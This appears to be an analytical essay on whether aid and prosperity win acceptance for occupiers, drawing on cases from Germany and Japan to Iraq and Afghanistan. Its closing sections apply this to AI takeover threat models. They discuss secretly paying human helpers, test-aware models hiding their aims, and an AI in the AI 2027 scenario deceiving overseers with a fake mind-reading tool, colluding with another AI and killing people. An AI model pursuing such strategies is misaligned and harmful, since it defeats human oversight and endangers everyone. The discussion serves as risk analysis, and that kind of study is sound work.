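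Evidence from the Philippines suggests that local insurgents, and not only outsiders, attack aid. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014) compared municipalities just poor enough to qualify for a large development programme with others that narrowly missed the threshold. Casualties rose sharply in those that qualified, mostly because insurgents attacked while officials were still preparing the projects. The insurgents were largely home-grown, and they seem to have attacked because they feared that the programme would weaken their popular support. Rebels who depend on villagers may thus have the most to lose from a successful project, though attacking it risks angering those villagers.

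The border districts also count against the argument from opportunity cost. Incomes rose and unemployment fell there, yet violence increased. In the interior, violence fell without any clear improvement in either. Fighters based in Pakistan would not have been looking for work in a Nangarhar village, so better jobs there would hardly have tempted them to stop fighting. The theory may still hold for local recruits, but not for places where outsiders do the fighting.

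### The military's own aid

American officers in Afghanistan also had CERP money, which had seemed to reduce attacks in Iraq after 2006. Their handbook was called *Money as a Weapons System*. Officers chose the projects themselves, so no randomised comparison is possible.

The results were worse than in Iraq. Child, in *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* (2014), found that CERP spending across Afghanistan from 2005 to 2009 had no discernible effect on violence. Chou, in *Violence and development assistance in Afghanistan* (2012), found no statistically significant reduction in violence from spending on CERP, the National Solidarity Programme or a USAID programme. Both studies followed the approach that Berman and colleagues had used in Iraq, so method alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

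The one exception Chou found was that small CERP projects appeared somewhat effective when officers made them conditional on information. This is what the Iraq model predicts, and it suggests that the conditions mattered more than the amount of money. Sexton (2016) found that military aid reduced insurgent violence in districts the government controlled but increased it where control was contested. If that is right, the national average could be near zero even though aid had strong effects in opposite directions.

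Most of this research infers public opinion from the number of attacks. Poulter's doctoral thesis, *Winning hearts and minds?* (2025), instead matched records of CERP projects with the answers that 38,805 Afghans in 381 districts gave to an annual opinion survey between 2008 and 2013. People in districts with more projects were less likely to say that the government was doing a good job. This held for national, provincial and local government, and under several changes to the statistical method.

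Poulter's thesis suggests that CERP failed to produce the large, visible gain in popularity its supporters had expected, but it does not show that the projects turned people against the government. As in Iraq, the money tended to go where there was fighting, and people who live amid fighting have good reason to think their government is failing. Poulter controlled for a range of differences between people and districts, but such controls are less reliable than random selection.

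Who received credit for the projects may explain part of the contrast with the village grants. The National Solidarity Programme was presented to villagers as a government programme, and signs at every project said so. More than 70 per cent of people in the 2009 survey named the central government as the sponsor, although foreigners were paying. A bridge that American soldiers had commissioned and inspected was harder to present as the government's work, and may have reminded people that their own officials had not built one. In 2012, Beath and colleagues warned against extending their results to projects run by foreign troops.

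### Cash and training in Kandahar

Jason Lyall, Yang-Yang Zhou and Kosuke Imai tested what happens when aid goes directly to the people most likely to fight, which neither the grants nor CERP shows. Their study, *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (2020), took place in Kandahar, the southern city where the Taliban movement began. They worked with Mercy Corps, an aid organisation that was running vocational courses for poor young people, many of them displaced by the war. Mercy Corps has since pointed out in War on the Rocks that it designed the courses to help trainees find work, not to counter extremism.

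The researchers randomly assigned 2,597 young people to receive training, a single payment of $75, both or neither. Asking people in Kandahar outright whether they backed the Taliban would have been dangerous and probably useless, so the researchers used indirect questions, such as whether people liked a policy more or less after hearing that one side had endorsed it.

Training alone improved people's livelihoods but had little effect on which side they supported. Cash alone did not raise incomes. It briefly increased support for the government, but this soon reversed and left recipients somewhat more favourable to the Taliban. Only training and cash together produced a lasting increase in support for the government, which was still visible eight months later.

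The group that received only training is the most informative about whether prosperity leads to acceptance. Its members were better off for a reason unrelated to their politics, yet their loyalties hardly changed. Lyall and colleagues concluded that aid changes minds by showing that a government is competent and committed, rather than by making people richer. On that reading, training followed by a payment looked like a serious effort, whereas $75 on its own seemed generous for only a few weeks. However, the experiment measured sympathies rather than violence, and only over eight months.

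### Supporting the government and accepting the troops

These experiments mainly measured support for the Afghan government, which is different from acceptance of a foreign army. A farmer may think well of a district governor who brought electricity and still want the foreign soldiers to leave, or he may despise the governor but want the soldiers to stay because he fears the Taliban more.

The village grants slightly improved opinions of ISAF soldiers in the interior, though Beath and colleagues were cautious about this result. Gratitude is unlikely to explain it, since hardly anyone thought that foreigners had paid for the projects. Villagers may instead have thought better of everyone in charge because they felt that things were going well.

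In a national poll for ABC News, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD in December 2009, about two-thirds of Afghans supported the presence of American troops, but fewer than four in ten thought the United States was doing a good job in their country. Many seem to have regarded the soldiers as necessary protection that they did not much like.

Foreign troops had a harder time in the Pashtun areas where the Taliban were strongest. Lyall, Graeme Blair and Imai interviewed 2,754 men in 204 villages there for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013). Men whom ISAF had harmed supported it less and the Taliban more, but men whom the Taliban had harmed did not become more favourable to ISAF. This fits poorly with the Iraq model, in which rebel violence gives people another reason to help the government. It also means that a foreign army has to use its aid to make up for its own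 raids and air strikes, because the enemy's violence wins it little support.

Channelling aid through a local government avoids some of this difficulty. The Japanese blamed their own cabinet for hunger, and wells built with aid were supposed to earn the Afghan government credit. But this works only while the government can survive and people think it is worth having.

### The collapse of August 2021

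In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its forces, and in April 2021 President Joe Biden confirmed that they would all leave. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August, after President Ashraf Ghani fled. The government officially had about 300,000 soldiers and police. According to the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for reconstruction spending, the United States had by then set aside roughly $145 billion for reconstruction, more than half of it for those forces.

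Some of the support measured in surveys was probably not real. Interviewers could not reach many areas under Taliban control, and some respondents must have told a stranger what seemed safe. But in the Asia Foundation's 2019 national survey, 85 per cent of people said they had no sympathy with the Taliban. Only an enormous error could turn that into a minority, so a majority preference for the government's enemies does not explain its fall.

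SIGAR's reviews point to other causes. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) treats the American decision to leave as the main cause. Afghan units had depended on American air strikes, and on foreign contractors to keep their own aircraft flying. The withdrawal removed both and convinced many soldiers that the war was lost. *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) adds that Ghani relied on a narrow circle of loyalists, that Washington had excluded his government from the talks with the Taliban, and that Afghan leaders never fully believed the Americans would go. It also blames corruption and an over-centralised state that had struggled to gain legitimacy.

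Corruption linked the aid to the government's collapse. Money on this scale gave officials a great deal to steal, and police whose commanders had stolen their wages had little reason to die for the government. In *Stabilization* (2018), SIGAR had already concluded that the gains from American programmes in contested districts rarely lasted after foreign troops and civilians left. If so, the aid had not bought goodwill that could sustain the government without foreign soldiers.

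People could also answer a survey without risking their lives, but resisting the Taliban in August 2021 could get a man killed. His choice depended more on which side he expected to win than on which side he liked. Once a few garrisons had surrendered, soldiers in the next town could see that they would be fighting alone, and many commanders negotiated terms. An eight-point rise in approval would not have changed their prospects.

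The government's collapse in 2021 cannot show whether the village grants had worked. Balkh and Herat, two of the provinces where the grants had improved opinions of the government, fell within days of the rest. Researchers also cannot check whether villages in the programme held out longer than the comparison villages, because those had begun to receive their own grants in 2012.

After the Taliban takeover, most foreign aid stopped, the US government froze the Afghan central bank's reserves in the United States, and the economy shrank by about a quarter in two years. Many Afghans went hungry. The Taliban faced scattered protests, many of them by women, and some armed resistance in the north-east, but no general revolt.

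## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Comparing the cases helps to separate the effect of living standards from the effects of defeat, fear and politics. The table lists the Soviet zone of Germany, Okinawa and southern Korea separately because people there responded differently from their neighbours.

| Case | Living standards at the start | Direction | When acquiescence appeared | What else was present | Outcome |
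|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Germany, 1945–49 | Hunger | Poor until 1948, then much better | Within months | Total defeat, fear of the Soviet Union | No insurgency |
| Soviet zone and East Germany, 1945–53 | Hunger | Heavy extraction, then slow recovery | Within months | Total defeat, Soviet troops | Revolt in June 1953 |
| Japan, 1945–52 | Near-starvation | Slow recovery, boom only from 1950 | Within weeks | Total defeat, the emperor's order, a Japanese cabinet | No armed resistance |
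| Okinawa, 1945–72 | Ruin | Rapid growth in the 1960s | From the start | Seized farmland, ties to Japan | Mostly peaceful campaign to rejoin Japan |
| Southern Korea, 1945–48 | Poor, but little war damage | Food short, prices soaring | For about a year | Demand for independence, colonial-era police | Revolt in autumn 1946 |
| Taiwan, 1895–1945 | Poor | Growth until about 1929, then flat | Mostly after 1902, more fully after 1915 | Force, favours for local notables | Mainly legal opposition |
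| Korea, 1910–45 | Poorer than Taiwan | Growth | Partial, after 1919 | A long-established state, a displaced elite | Mass protests in 1919, later guerrillas abroad |
| West Bank and Gaza, from 1967 | Low | Rapid growth in the 1970s, then flat | Early 1970s to 1987 | Israeli army, settlements | Revolts in 1987 and 2000 |
| Iraq, 2003–11 | Poor after war and sanctions | Power cuts, high unemployment | Partial, from 2007 | Sectarian war, Sunni tribes changing sides | Fewer attacks, but troops still unpopular |
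| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | Very poor | Growth until about 2012, then stagnation | Widespread at first, then shrinking | Taliban havens in Pakistan, corrupt government | Government fell in 2021 |

Ten cases are too few for statistical analysis, and half of them began when the same war ended. But they are enough to test some of the simpler claims about material benefits, because one clear counterexample refutes a claim that something is always necessary or always sufficient.

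### Relief, prosperity and the amount of aid

MacArthur and Clay both believed that an occupier must provide relief to prevent disorder. The cases support a narrower claim, that hunger can cause unrest but is not enough on its own to cause a revolt. Hunger brought crowds onto the streets in the Ruhr and Tokyo, and it contributed to the revolt in southern Korea. But only the Koreans attacked police stations, and they also wanted independence. People in the French zone of Germany had the lowest rations of the four zones and did not revolt.

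None of these occupiers let a large population starve, so the cases cannot show what would have happened without any relief. Relief probably prevented many deaths and larger food riots. There is much less reason to think it prevented an insurgency. Palestinians revolted in 1987 and 2000, when most of them had enough to eat.

The cases give less support to the claim that prosperity is enough to secure acceptance. Incomes roughly tripled in the West Bank and Gaza, and output per head nearly doubled in colonial Korea, yet both populations resisted. Palestinian labourers shared in the gains, as did many Okinawans, who still voted to leave American rule, so resistance was not limited to places like Korea, where the occupier arguably took much of the growth. Prosperity may still delay resistance. Two decades passed before the first intifada, and jobs in Israel may have been one reason.

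Afghanistan had the most aid per person of the American cases but was not the most accepting of occupation. The United States set aside more than $3,500 for reconstruction for each of roughly 40 million Afghans, though over half went to the security forces. Iraqis had received about $1,000 each by the end of 2007. Western Germans got about $60 each from GARIOA and the Marshall Plan, and the Japanese about $25. Inflation accounts for only some of these differences.

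This comparison is biased against finding that aid works, because occupiers spend more where they face more trouble. But it does rule out the idea that a large enough budget will reliably produce acquiescence. Many more studies address the separate question of whether aid makes a violent place somewhat calmer than it would otherwise have been.

### Reviews of aid and violence

In a systematic review, reviewers search for every study of a question that meets fixed standards, so they cannot choose only the ones they like. Zürcher's *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?* (2017) was the first systematic review on this subject. It covered 19 studies and concluded that aid in conflict zones was more likely to worsen violence than to reduce it. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds and assesses such research, gives the review a "low" confidence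 rating in its *Building Peaceful Societies Evidence Gap Map*.

For his 2020 update, which 3ie published, Zürcher screened more than 11,000 studies and kept 32, covering 34 separate cases. His list of results breaks down like this:

| Type of aid | More violence | Less violence | No effect | Depended on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military officers' projects (CERP) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Projects chosen by communities | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
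| Jobs and training | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cash for poor families | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanitarian and food aid | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several types together | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Large infrastructure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

(Zürcher's summary gives 14 harmful results and 8 null ones, so he seems to have counted one study differently there.)

No type of aid consistently reduced violence. Humanitarian and food aid has the worst record, but the best-known of those five studies is in some doubt. That study, by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, found that a 10 per cent increase in American food aid raised the incidence of civil conflict by 0.7 percentage points, according to *Aid effectiveness and donor motives* (Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg, 2024). Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett later re-examined the result and judged it fragile, as the Center for Global Development's *US Aid Cuts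 Fueled Conflict in Africa* notes.

Counting results like this is crude. A study of one programme counts as much as a study of 125 countries, and some programmes appear several times. Three studies cover India's rural employment guarantee, for example, of which two found that it reduced violence and one that it increased it. Reviewers also have to assign mixed findings to a single category. Zürcher lists a study of CERP in Iraq as showing more violence because attacks on soldiers increased, although attacks on civilians fell.

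Reviewers disagree even about what individual studies found. Kai Gehring and colleagues studied World Bank and Chinese projects in Africa. Zürcher lists an early version of their study as showing less violence. Graham cites the published version as showing no effect, but Dreher and colleagues report that it found World Bank projects made conflict less likely and Chinese projects had no significant effect.

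The results that depended on circumstances are probably the most useful. One study of a village grant programme in the Philippines found that it led to 35 per cent fewer violent incidents by the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist group, but 41 per cent more by the communist New People's Army. The study's explanation, according to Zürcher, is that the grants eased the separatists' grievances but threatened the communists' popular support. Management also matters. In a study by the economist Jacob Moscona, the best-run World Bank projects made conflict up to 12 per cent less likely than the worst-run ones did, according to MIT SHASS's *Study*.

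Zürcher concludes that aid is most likely to reduce violence if a respected authority distributes it fairly, the projects are small and insurgents cannot sabotage them. Western Germany and Japan met the last condition because they had almost no insurgents, but that also left little violence for aid to reduce. Aid tends to be least likely to reduce violence in the places where an occupier most wants it to.

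Later reviews are a little more favourable. Hoeffler (2023), in *Aid and violence reduction*, calls the evidence mixed and finds no direct effect of development aid on armed conflict. Aid might still help indirectly by raising incomes, but there is little robust evidence that it increases growth, except in countries where a war has recently ended. This exception matters for occupiers because they often arrive just after a war. Dreher and colleagues are more positive, writing that many studies find benefits overall, though aid can also destabilise a country. Graham cites ten studies in which aid reduced conflict, five in which it increased it and two in which it had no effect. Graham's list is not a systematic count, and it omits the four studies of humanitarian aid in Zürcher's table, all of which found more violence.

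Findings on sudden aid cuts are more consistent. Graham found that conflict rose after the American cuts of 2025, as did Rohner and colleagues. The Center for Global Development found a smaller rise than either, of about 5 per cent, when it repeated and extended an analysis by Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026). These estimates cover different places and periods, so it is not surprising that they differ in size. Countries with stronger limits on executive power saw smaller increases, according to Harris Public Policy.

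Few of these studies measure acceptance of a foreign power. Dreher and colleagues review some that come closer by measuring whether aid makes people like the donor. An American programme against HIV/AIDS considerably improved opinions of the United States in the countries it helped. In an experiment in Bangladesh, telling people that the United States had paid for a health project slightly improved their opinion of the United States but did not change their opinion of its foreign policy. Many Germans reacted to the Marshall Plan in roughly the same way, welcoming it while doubting American motives. In autocracies, American aid seems to have increased hostility among people who lost out from it.

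### Edelstein's survey of 24 occupations

Edelstein identified 24 completed or long-running occupations since 1815, leaving out colonies, wartime conquests such as Germany's occupation of France, and United Nations missions. He also left out Iraq and Afghanistan because both occupations were still going on in 2004. Of the 24, seven succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed.

Success here means that the occupier secured its long-term interests at a reasonable cost, which Edelstein judged partly from the length of the occupation and the number of troops. He then coded whether the population recognised a need for help in rebuilding, whether it shared an enemy with the occupier, and whether it could believe that the occupier would leave:

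| Condition | Succeeded | Mixed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help in rebuilding needed | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Partly needed | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Not needed | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared external enemy | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Threat from groups inside the territory | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| No shared threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Believable promise to leave | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly believable | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Not believable | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Eleven of the thirteen occupations in which people did not need help rebuilding failed, while five of the seven in which they did need help succeeded. Edelstein's coding records whether people needed help, not how much they received, and neither of his appendices includes aid or living standards. The pattern is therefore consistent with reconstruction aid helping occupations succeed, but does not show that it did.

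Edelstein's claim that resources are necessary but not sufficient rests on reasoning rather than on the results of his survey. He argues that supplying basic goods and keeping order show people that the occupier has come to rebuild rather than plunder. But he thinks this doesn't explain why a great power would pay for years, or what would persuade people to set aside their wish to govern themselves. His cases give some support to the claim that resources are not sufficient. Britain built valuable infrastructure in Egypt after 1882, but the occupation still fed Egyptian nationalism. There is less support for the claim that resources are necessary, because he counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea as a success, though he says the Soviet Union did little to endear itself to the people it occupied.

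The larger problem is that six of the seven successful occupations came out of the Second World War; the other was the Allied occupation of France in 1815–18. Eight of the 24 occupations began between 1943 and 1945, and only one of those, the Soviet occupation of eastern Austria, failed outright. Of the other sixteen, one succeeded, three had mixed results and twelve failed. Anything peculiar to the 1940s, such as the scale of the defeat, the wealth of the United States or the start of the Cold War, could explain much of the pattern.

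Need still seems to matter outside the 1940s. All eleven of those occupations where people did not need help failed, compared with one of the other five. The effect of a shared enemy cannot be tested this way, because all seven cases date from the 1940s. None of the nine occupations outside the 1940s that tried to remake a country's politics and economy fully succeeded. Across all periods, six of the 17 occupations with that aim succeeded, compared with one of the seven that aimed only at security, but this difference depends on the cases from the 1940s.

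Someone who already knows how an occupation ended may find it easier to decide that the people needed help or believed the occupier's promises. Edelstein thinks his codings are fairly robust, but accepts that his three conditions are effects of success as well as causes, since people are more likely to see a need for an occupation that is well run. He rates the promise to leave western Germany as highly believable, yet in 1946 most Germans who offered a guess expected the Americans to stay for at least ten years.

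An occupation can also fail without any resistance. When American troops entered the Rhineland in western Germany after the First World War, they expected hatred and met very little. Edelstein codes that occupation as a failure because the Allies fell out and Germany became a threat again. He codes Okinawa and the neighbouring islands as a success, despite widespread passive resistance. His survey is therefore better evidence about what makes occupations worthwhile for the occupier than about what makes people acquiesce.

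### Explanations that do without aid

Edelstein's conditions (total defeat, a shared enemy and a believable promise to leave) are some of the main alternatives to a material explanation. Rule through local officials and plain force are two others.

Total defeat is consistent with the early calm in all parts of Germany, in Japan and in Okinawa, all of which became quiet without prosperity. Defeat also created the need for relief, so the two often appear together, but people stopped fighting before much relief arrived. Iraq's army was defeated even faster in 2003, but the short war left many of Saddam's supporters ready to fight. Southern Korea had not been defeated. Its people thought the war had freed them, which made another foreign government much harder to accept.

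A shared enemy helps explain why the calm in western Germany lasted. John McCloy, who became the senior American official there in 1949, recalled that the Americans could do no wrong in Berlin, where the Soviet threat was closest, but met more criticism elsewhere. In Japan, Yoshida believed that MacArthur had saved the northern island of Hokkaido from Soviet occupation. Edelstein doubts that Stalin still seriously wanted to take Japan, but people can be grateful for protection from a danger that has already passed. Even so, fear of the Soviet Union cannot be the main reason Japanese soldiers laid down their arms within weeks.

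In Iraq, a shared enemy explains the start of the improvement better than aid does, since Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda in 2006, before CERP had any detectable effect. Many Afghans also feared the Taliban and wanted foreign troops to stay. Their support helped the Americans for a time but did not save the Afghan government once the Americans left. In southern Korea, conservative leaders shared the Americans' fear of communism more than the public did. In the West Bank and Gaza, most Palestinians regarded Israel itself as the enemy.

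Occupiers find it hard to make a promise to leave believable. By one count, Britain declared its intention to leave Egypt nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907, but it did not fully leave until 1954. Edelstein thinks fixed deadlines are usually either unbelievable or harmful, because opponents can wait for the date to pass. He prefers a gradual handover of power as people cooperate, like the one the Allies carried out in southern Italy from 1943. His warning about deadlines later proved right in Afghanistan, where many soldiers gave up once they believed the Americans were leaving.

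The lack of such a promise helps to explain resistance in colonial Korea, the West Bank and Gaza, and southern Korea. But Okinawans hardly ever used violence, even though they had no date for their return to Japan until 1969. Taiwanese opponents of Japan also did not take up arms again on a large scale after 1915, although Japan meant to stay for good.

In Japan the Americans ruled through local officials, which protected them from blame, but they governed their zone of Germany directly and met no more resistance there. Edelstein finds that the choice between direct and indirect rule makes little difference overall. Local rulers are of little use if everyone can see that they are puppets. According to an American officer who served in Haiti during the US occupation of 1915 to 1934, the organisers of one election found 400 people who would vote for the approved candidate, announced the opening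 of the polls five minutes beforehand, and closed them when the 400 had voted.

Force was an important reason for acquiescence in Taiwan, where Japanese troops killed thousands of guerrillas before most people gave up armed resistance. It also helps to explain why East Germany stayed fairly quiet for decades after 1953 and why mass protest in Korea became rarer after 1919, but harsh rule had not prevented the Korean protests of that year. In western Germany and Japan, people stayed quiet while the garrisons shrank, so visible force does not explain their acquiescence, although everyone knew how badly the last war had ended.

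Together, these explanations can account for acquiescence in western Germany and Japan with no role for reconstruction aid, and probably with only a small role for relief. They also account for most of the resistance in both periods of Korean history, and for the collapse in Afghanistan. They explain a good deal about Taiwan, but Japan won over local notables there partly by granting them profitable licences, a material benefit even if it reached few people.

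In other cases, material conditions are harder to leave out of the explanation. Defeat and Soviet troops explain why East Germans were quiet in 1945, but not why they revolted in 1953. The demand for more work at the same pay was a major cause of that revolt. In the West Bank and Gaza, political grievances explain why people rebelled, but the loss of jobs made the second revolt more violent. In Iraq, wages paid by the United States probably helped keep tens of thousands of former insurgents on the government's side after 2006.

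Okinawa fits least well, because a popular movement to end American rule led to almost no violence. Rising incomes may partly explain this, but Okinawans had been peaceful when they were very poor. Memories of the battle in 1945 and the hope that Tokyo would eventually negotiate the islands' return seem at least as likely to have restrained them.

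## How an AI could use abundance to buy compliance

Every occupier in these cases was a state that ruled through human soldiers, clerks, policemen and local notables. Some AI researchers worry about rule by AI systems instead. In their scenario, companies build systems that match or surpass people at almost all mental work, and run millions of copies. Training leaves these systems with aims that nobody chose, and they cooperate to take or keep power over humanity.

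Developers might not notice such aims in time, because a system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well until it no longer had to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in a podcast interview that he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn against people under present conditions (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Many researchers consider this much less likely. But if AI systems did set out to take power, they would have some of the same reasons General MacArthur had to keep people fed and content.

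### Why compliance would be worth paying for

AI systems run on chips in data centres. People build and guard those data centres, repair the power stations, own the land and command the armies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even keeping order and collecting taxes depend on widespread voluntary compliance, and that autocrats also need a degree of support or acquiescence. An AI that had seized a country's computers would need this compliance too. It could stop paying the workers at a power station, but it would need them to repair the turbines until it had enough robots.

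Coercing the world's population would take a lot of labour. The US Army's counterinsurgency manual gave 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents as a usual minimum. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to 164 million, several times the number of soldiers now serving worldwide. Fewer robots might be enough because they can work around the clock, but someone would have to build them first. Making 164 million at a steady million a month would take nearly 14 years. If production started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take about three and a half years.

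People's compliance would be most valuable to the AI early on, and less so as the factories multiplied. Killing people at the start would not work instead, because the electricity supply would soon fail without people to keep it running.

An AI might want to buy helpers before a takeover, public indifference during it, and quiet afterwards. These purchases differ greatly in price and in how they would work.

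### Helpers before a takeover

An AI with no property of its own would need people to rent servers, sign contracts and take delivery of machines. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described how it might get their help. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, and Karnofsky estimates that whoever built the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and grow into the billions.

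People could still switch the computers off if they noticed what was happening. Karnofsky therefore expects the AI systems to want a safe site, which human allies would officially own. The systems might win these allies with valuable inventions, instructions for making money, or honest promises of better treatment once AI was in charge. They might also use deception, blackmail and threats.

The material part of this is conditional aid, since the helper gets paid only while he helps. It might work better for an AI than it did for American officers in Iraq and Afghanistan, who often could not tell what their money had achieved. An AI that handled a helper's accounts and messages could check every task. It would also be cheap, since paying 100,000 helpers $1 million a year each would cost $100 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of world output. The Americans paid about as many Sons of Iraq roughly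 $360 million a year in total.

Many of the helpers would not know whom they were working for. A landlord might let a warehouse to an unknown company at twice the normal rent without knowingly acquiescing to anything. Secrecy would matter because some people would report an open offer to the police. If one person in 1,000 would do so, an AI that made 1,000 open offers would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure (1 − 0.999^1,000). It would do better to approach few people openly and hire the rest through ordinary firms.

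All this might take longer than Karnofsky's numbers imply. A company that suddenly had hundreds of millions of new workers would struggle to find useful work for them, and new drugs or machines would still need trials, factories and official approval. Governments would probably also guard such valuable computers closely, though a guarded site with its own power supply might suit the AI well if it could win over the guards.

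Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI systems, and these systems would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the systems preferred to cooperate against people. Otherwise, the systems might have to compete for human allies, as the British and French competed for Native American allies in the eighteenth century by giving them gifts. The British cut back their gifts after defeating the French.

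In Karnofsky's account, AI systems could defeat humanity without ever needing to please the general public. He uses "defeat" to mean that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Their human helpers matter because they give the AI systems time and space to build the means to do this.

### Public indifference during the takeover

Prosperity plays a much larger part in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario written as a guess at the next few years. In the darker of its two endings, an American company keeps racing a Chinese rival and deploys a misaligned system called Agent-5.

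By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still switch it off, so it works through existing politics. It trades favours among politicians and gives officials such good advice that they would hate to lose it. In 2028 it begins to transform the economy. Many people lose their jobs, but tax revenues soar, and politicians who take its advice are unusually generous to the unemployed. Others move to special economic zones, where they build robot factories under its direction for enormous salaries and shares in the business. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

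When the zones become overcrowded in 2029, governments around the world agree to create more, partly because early investors have become trillionaires. Early the next year, the AI gets permission to build in populated areas. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this would once have provoked resistance, and they attribute the lack of it to the trillions of dollars at stake and the AI's hold over governments and the media.

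Of the routes from benefits to acquiescence, opportunity cost is the closest match, because people who are doing well have more to lose by making trouble. This fits the workers and investors in the zones, but it fits the unemployed less well. A wage discourages a man from fighting partly because he cannot work and fight at the same time. A basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone without conditions, leaves him free all day, and he receives it even if he spends that time planning sabotage. It deters him only if he expects to lose it if he is caught.

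The scenario also relies heavily on deception, so it is weak evidence of what money alone could achieve. Agent-5 gives its overseers a fake mind-reading tool that reports its thoughts are harmless. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while its Chinese counterpart makes the same argument in Beijing. The two systems then arrange a peace treaty that replaces both with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves their aims. Most people conclude that the developers have solved the problem of misaligned AI, and grow more confident with each week that passes without a disaster.

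People who believe this do not think they have a foreign ruler, so they are not putting up with one in return for a good income. Presidents and managers are still in their posts, though many do their jobs only as a formality. The Americans also ruled Japan through a Japanese cabinet, but the Japanese knew that MacArthur was in charge.

Prosperity could make a population indifferent to losing power even if no AI were trying to buy its compliance. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies and governments might replace people with AI one decision at a time, because those that refused would fall behind their competitors. People could stay rich in absolute terms through investments, redistribution or a basic income while losing their say in how the economy develops, and growth would hide that loss.

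### Quiet after a takeover

Once AI did nearly all the work, payments would probably keep people quiet mainly by making them dependent. Palestinians who lost a permit to work in Israel could sometimes find a job at home or in the Gulf. After a complete takeover there might be no other employer, and the ruler could stop one person's income without affecting his neighbour's. The ruler might not need to threaten anyone, since people could see this risk for themselves.

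In *AI 2027*, by late 2029 most people have either a pretend job or a luxurious basic income. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and new entertainment is endless. People who are still frightened can enjoy all this or write angry posts that have no effect. The successor system has presumably earned some credit by governing well, which is the route to legitimacy that Hechter describes, although human politicians would get part of that credit.

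But everyone in the story also knows that the machines would win a war. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that most people would not resist anyway, because the AI controls the political institutions so thoroughly. Because the story combines overwhelming force with material comfort, it is hard to say how much the comfort contributes to people's compliance.

In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its expansion and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Its generosity had given it time to build robots, and that generosity ends when it no longer needs people (whether any AI would have reason to continue is a separate question). *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar outcome without a massacre. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages, and uses machines as soldiers, no longer needs its citizens' cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might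 then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable while entertainment stayed cheap.

These stories hardly mention hunger as something an AI might relieve, which seems an oversight. A contested takeover could easily interrupt shipping, banking and electricity. Whoever restored them would be in the position of the Americans in Tokyo in 1946, who had grain to hand out and a public that was grateful, or at least preoccupied.

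### The same abundance with people in charge

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, a more hopeful scenario that sets out a policy called Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other. They open their AI research to inspection and delay building AI that far exceeds human ability until 2040. The project recommends this plan but does not forecast that governments will adopt it.

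Plan A includes much larger payments than most governments have ever considered. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and some of Plan A, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. These figures take into account a steep fall in prices. They need some caution, because the dividend rises 64-fold in two years while the plan limits economic growth to one doubling a year. Alexander explains that the dividend is tied to the supply of computing power, which grows faster than the economy.

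According to Rodriguez and Cox, the money comes from selling tradable permits for computing power, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Kokotajlo said in the interview that people's material needs would be "more than met", but he also expected the period to be bewildering and to destroy the existing political factions, so he does not assume that wealth will keep people calm.

In this scenario the dividend comes from elected or at least human governments, which keep the AI systems in guarded data centres. In *AI 2027* a similar income comes from governments that AI secretly controls. A family in either world could receive a generous monthly payment and learn almost nothing from it about who was in charge. The same small group produced both scenarios, so the comparison is not independent evidence, but it shows that the group sees no necessary link between abundance and submission.

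Plan A also includes the reverse bargain, in which people would be ready to trade with an AI that escaped instead of treating it purely as an enemy.

### What it would cost to pay everyone

World output is now about $120 trillion a year. The table shows what it would cost to give each of 8.2 billion people a fixed yearly income at today's prices:

| Income per person | Total cost a year | Share of today's output | Share of an output ten times larger |
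|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $8.2 trillion | 7% | 0.7% |
| $5,000 | $41 trillion | 34% | 3.4% |
| $10,000 | $82 trillion | 68% | 6.8% |
| $25,000 | $205 trillion | 171% | 17% |

The Marshall Plan took a little over 1 per cent of American output while it lasted. An income of $10,000 for everyone would take about six times that share of world output, even in a world ten times richer. Output would have to grow about 60-fold for the shares to match. In *AI 2040*, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project, and the payments would then take about a third of 1 per cent of it.

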